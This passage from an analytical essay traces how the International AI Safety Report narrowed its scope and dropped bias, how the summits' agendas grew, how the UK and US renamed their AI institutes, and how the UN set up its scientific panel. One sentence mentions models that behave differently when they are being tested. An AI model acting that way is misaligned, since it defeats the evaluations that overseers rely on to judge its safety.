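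The section also covered much of what fairness researchers study. It traced bias through eight stages, from collecting data to learning from users' feedback. In one example, a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi works badly because its developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. The section reported that research on age and disability lagged behind research on race and gender. As evidence, it cited the 2023 FAccT conference, where studies were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age.

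They also explained that it may be mathematically impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a bank's software predicts which loan applicants will default, and 50 of 100 younger applicants and 20 of 100 older ones would do so. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default. It therefore flags 50 younger applicants, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 older ones, 4 of them wrongly. The software treats the groups equally on these two reasonable measures, but the bank would refuse loans to 20% of the 50 younger people who would have repaid and only 5% of the 80 older ones.

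Software cannot choose between these measures, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The writers added that some researchers consider the conflict smaller in practice than in theory, and that bias can often be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Fairness researchers have spent years on this question, and a panel made up only of loss-of-control researchers might have missed it.

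A weaker version of Roytburg and Miller's claim is easier to defend. The 2025 edition excluded narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, though Bengio's team said such systems can cause harm, such as biased hiring decisions. The team used evidence from narrow systems where it helped, but much of the software that AI ethics and fairness researchers audit was formally outside the scope. The table of contents has no section on accountability or the right to appeal a decision, two of the field's main subjects.

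The report's classification of risks also favoured a technical explanation of bias. It divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put bias under malfunctions, alongside unreliable answers and loss of control. It defined bias as systematic errors in algorithmic systems, though it named existing social inequalities as one possible source. Ethics researchers who trace bias to institutions would not call it a malfunction. Dobbe similarly complained that the report relied too heavily on technical remedies.

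The writers also needed criteria for which evidence to trust, so they looked for original research that engages with earlier work, discusses objections, describes its methods and limitations, and has influenced other scientists. These criteria are sensible for a review of the science, and a good audit would meet them all. A delivery driver's testimony or a court's findings would meet fewer of them, although both can show how a harm happened. The criteria therefore suited computer scientists on the ethics side better than lawyers or campaigners.

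### The narrower edition of 2026

After the interim edition, Bengio, the chair, wanted to broaden the report. He admitted that lack of time had left many issues unaddressed or only briefly covered, and promised more on the environment and unequal access to AI. The team had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had consulted very few civil society organisations. The 2025 edition added reviewers from companies and civil society, and gave about eleven pages to the environment.

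Bengio and colleagues restricted the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They said in a footnote that the previous edition had also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which had taken up about 29 of the 95 pages on risks in 2025. A short update published in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had already shown a sign of the change. Its highlights covered capabilities, safeguards, employment, and models that behave differently when they are being tested, but not bias. Leavy, Marda, Narayanan and Nelson were all advisers to the update.

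Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation and gives two reasons for it. A careful review is most useful where the science is most uncertain, and a narrower report can complement others, including the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Neither reason implies that bias is unimportant. Policymakers already have a lot of evidence on discrimination and, in many countries, laws against it. They have much less to guide them when a company says its new model might help a novice make a weapon.

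The edition does not apply the test of uncertainty consistently, however. It kept a section on AI-generated content and crime, including fake intimate images, even though Bengio and colleagues wrote that there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media. They could answer that such fakes improve as models do, which ties them to the most advanced models, but this is partly true of bias as well. The previous edition had reported newly discovered and subtler forms of bias in the latest general-purpose systems, such as models responding differently to people who write in African American English.

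The new scope kept some of the ethics side's subjects. Labour markets still had their own section, which reported no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed jobs such as writing. A new section on human autonomy covered automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, which both groups study. Reliability also stayed. An official dealing with a system that wrongly stops benefit payments would find some useful material, but would have to look elsewhere for evidence on which claimants the system treats worst.

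The four advisers from the ethics side stayed on when one of their main subjects was dropped from the agenda. They may have supported the change, opposed it or concentrated on other chapters, so the change does not prove that anyone ignored them. The writers consider reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate", and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. A government therefore cannot cite the list of advisers as proof that ethics researchers endorsed the scope or the findings.

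### From Paris to New Delhi

The summits took on more topics as the report's scope narrowed. In May 2024, the hosts of the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to safety on the agenda. France renamed its February 2025 event the AI Action Summit, and it covered AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues set out three options for the scope of the AI summits: only the governance of advanced AI, advanced AI together with its opportunities, or advanced AI and a range of other subjects, as in Paris. They feared that a broad agenda would draw the summits into wider social disputes, like those over social media, and they wanted to keep advanced AI at the centre because no other forum was dedicated to it. They proposed dividing the summits into two tracks, one for leading companies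 and countries with advanced AI capabilities to discuss risks and rules, and another for a larger set of countries to discuss AI in the public interest.

A fairness researcher would not fit easily into either track, because the risk track would deal with advanced systems and the other would mainly explore opportunities. Members of the risk track would also run the whole series and choose its hosts, so the countries that build AI would decide how much time went to AI's effects on everyone else. The memo's many authors included Bengio and a Google DeepMind researcher, but none listed an affiliation with an institute devoted to AI ethics or fairness. They noted that not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

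The Paris summit also showed that a longer agenda does not necessarily give either group of researchers more influence. US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. Many people worried about catastrophic risk were disappointed that the summit did so little about it, while people concerned with workers' rights gained a place on the agenda but no binding commitments.

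India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. Its organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress and set up seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI and others on skills, social inclusion and access to computing resources. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. He also listed concentration of power among the report's subjects, although it has no section of that name.

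Inclusion in this sense is mostly about whether poorer countries can use and build AI. Fairness researchers study part of that problem, such as models that fail in languages that are rare in their training data. But economists, engineers and development officials know more about computing costs and power supplies, so the wider agenda brought in experts who belong to neither group.

### The British and American institutes

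Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, and at first it also examined their social effects. In early results published in February 2024, it reported that a language model gave a young person different career advice depending on details such as the parents' wealth. The staff of a safety institute had, in effect, carried out a fairness audit.

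On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was an unusually plain statement by a government that bias, a main subject of fairness research, did not belong in the work of its main body of AI risk experts.

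A division of labour could justify this decision. Britain already had a data protection regulator and an equality commission, which could act against discriminatory software, whereas no other public body had the staff to test whether advanced models could help with weapons. But neither regulator had comparable access to unreleased models, so the officials best able to detect a new kind of bias early would no longer have been looking for it.

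The research agenda the institute published in 2025 went beyond weapons and hacking, though, to include criminal misuse, the autonomy of AI systems, their influence on people's beliefs and society's resilience to them. Its staff also help run the secretariat of Bengio's report. Some social scientists therefore still have a place there, provided their questions concern security, manipulation or dependence on AI.

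The United States changed direction more sharply, and the change affected safety researchers too. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed another calling for AI systems free from ideological bias. In March, Wired reported that the government's standards agency had sent new instructions to the researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. The instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". They also dropped a request for tools to find discriminatory behaviour, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

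The word "bias" had thus changed its meaning. In Buolamwini and Gebru's audit it meant unequal error rates, whereas "ideological bias" means that a model leans towards some political opinions. Researchers can measure this leaning too, and the 2025 edition of Bengio's report discussed studies of it. But it is a different subject, because someone could remove a model's political leaning completely without making its decisions any fairer.

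In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new instructions were to work with companies on voluntary standards and to evaluate foreign AI systems and demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That September it published an evaluation of how secure the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were and how much they repeated Chinese government positions. In early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

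Testing for weapons and hacking survived in America under a new name, but the work on discrimination did not. Safety researchers kept the part of their programme that overlaps with national security and had to fit their concerns about loss of control into it. Neither country's government claimed that new evidence had shown discrimination to be less harmful than before. These were political decisions about what public institutes are for, and they are little help in deciding which researchers are experts.

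### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations drew the line broadly. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and to summarise it each year without recommending particular policies. They present the summary to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new meeting for governments whose first session was due in Geneva in July 2026.

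The secretary-general proposed the 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. He had to balance regions and sexes as well as fields of expertise, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the same month that Bengio and colleagues published the narrower edition meant to complement the panel's work.

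Bengio is the best-known safety researcher on the panel. The ethics side is well represented, including by Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist who has audited online advertising systems for discrimination. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, are also close to that side. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, has experience of disinformation campaigns. Most of the remaining members work on machine learning or its applications and belong to neither the safety nor the ethics side.

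Several people serve both bodies. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 report, and Balaraman Ravindran had been India's nominee to its earlier advisory panels. The same scientists can therefore define risk narrowly in one place and broadly in another, depending on their mandate. The 2026 edition's scope is thus unlikely to simply reflect a belief that bias researchers are not experts.

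The forty panel members have to cover health, education, employment, discrimination, security and loss of control in one summary, which will leave little room for each. Detailed evidence on dangerous capabilities will probably continue to come from Bengio's report and the national institutes, so governments that want both this detail and broader advice will have to read more than one document.

The weight of official recognition also depends on which states give it. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, voted against and had objected that the panel went beyond the UN's role. It is also not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues name as nominating advisers in 2026, although an official from its commerce department served on the advisory panel in 2025.
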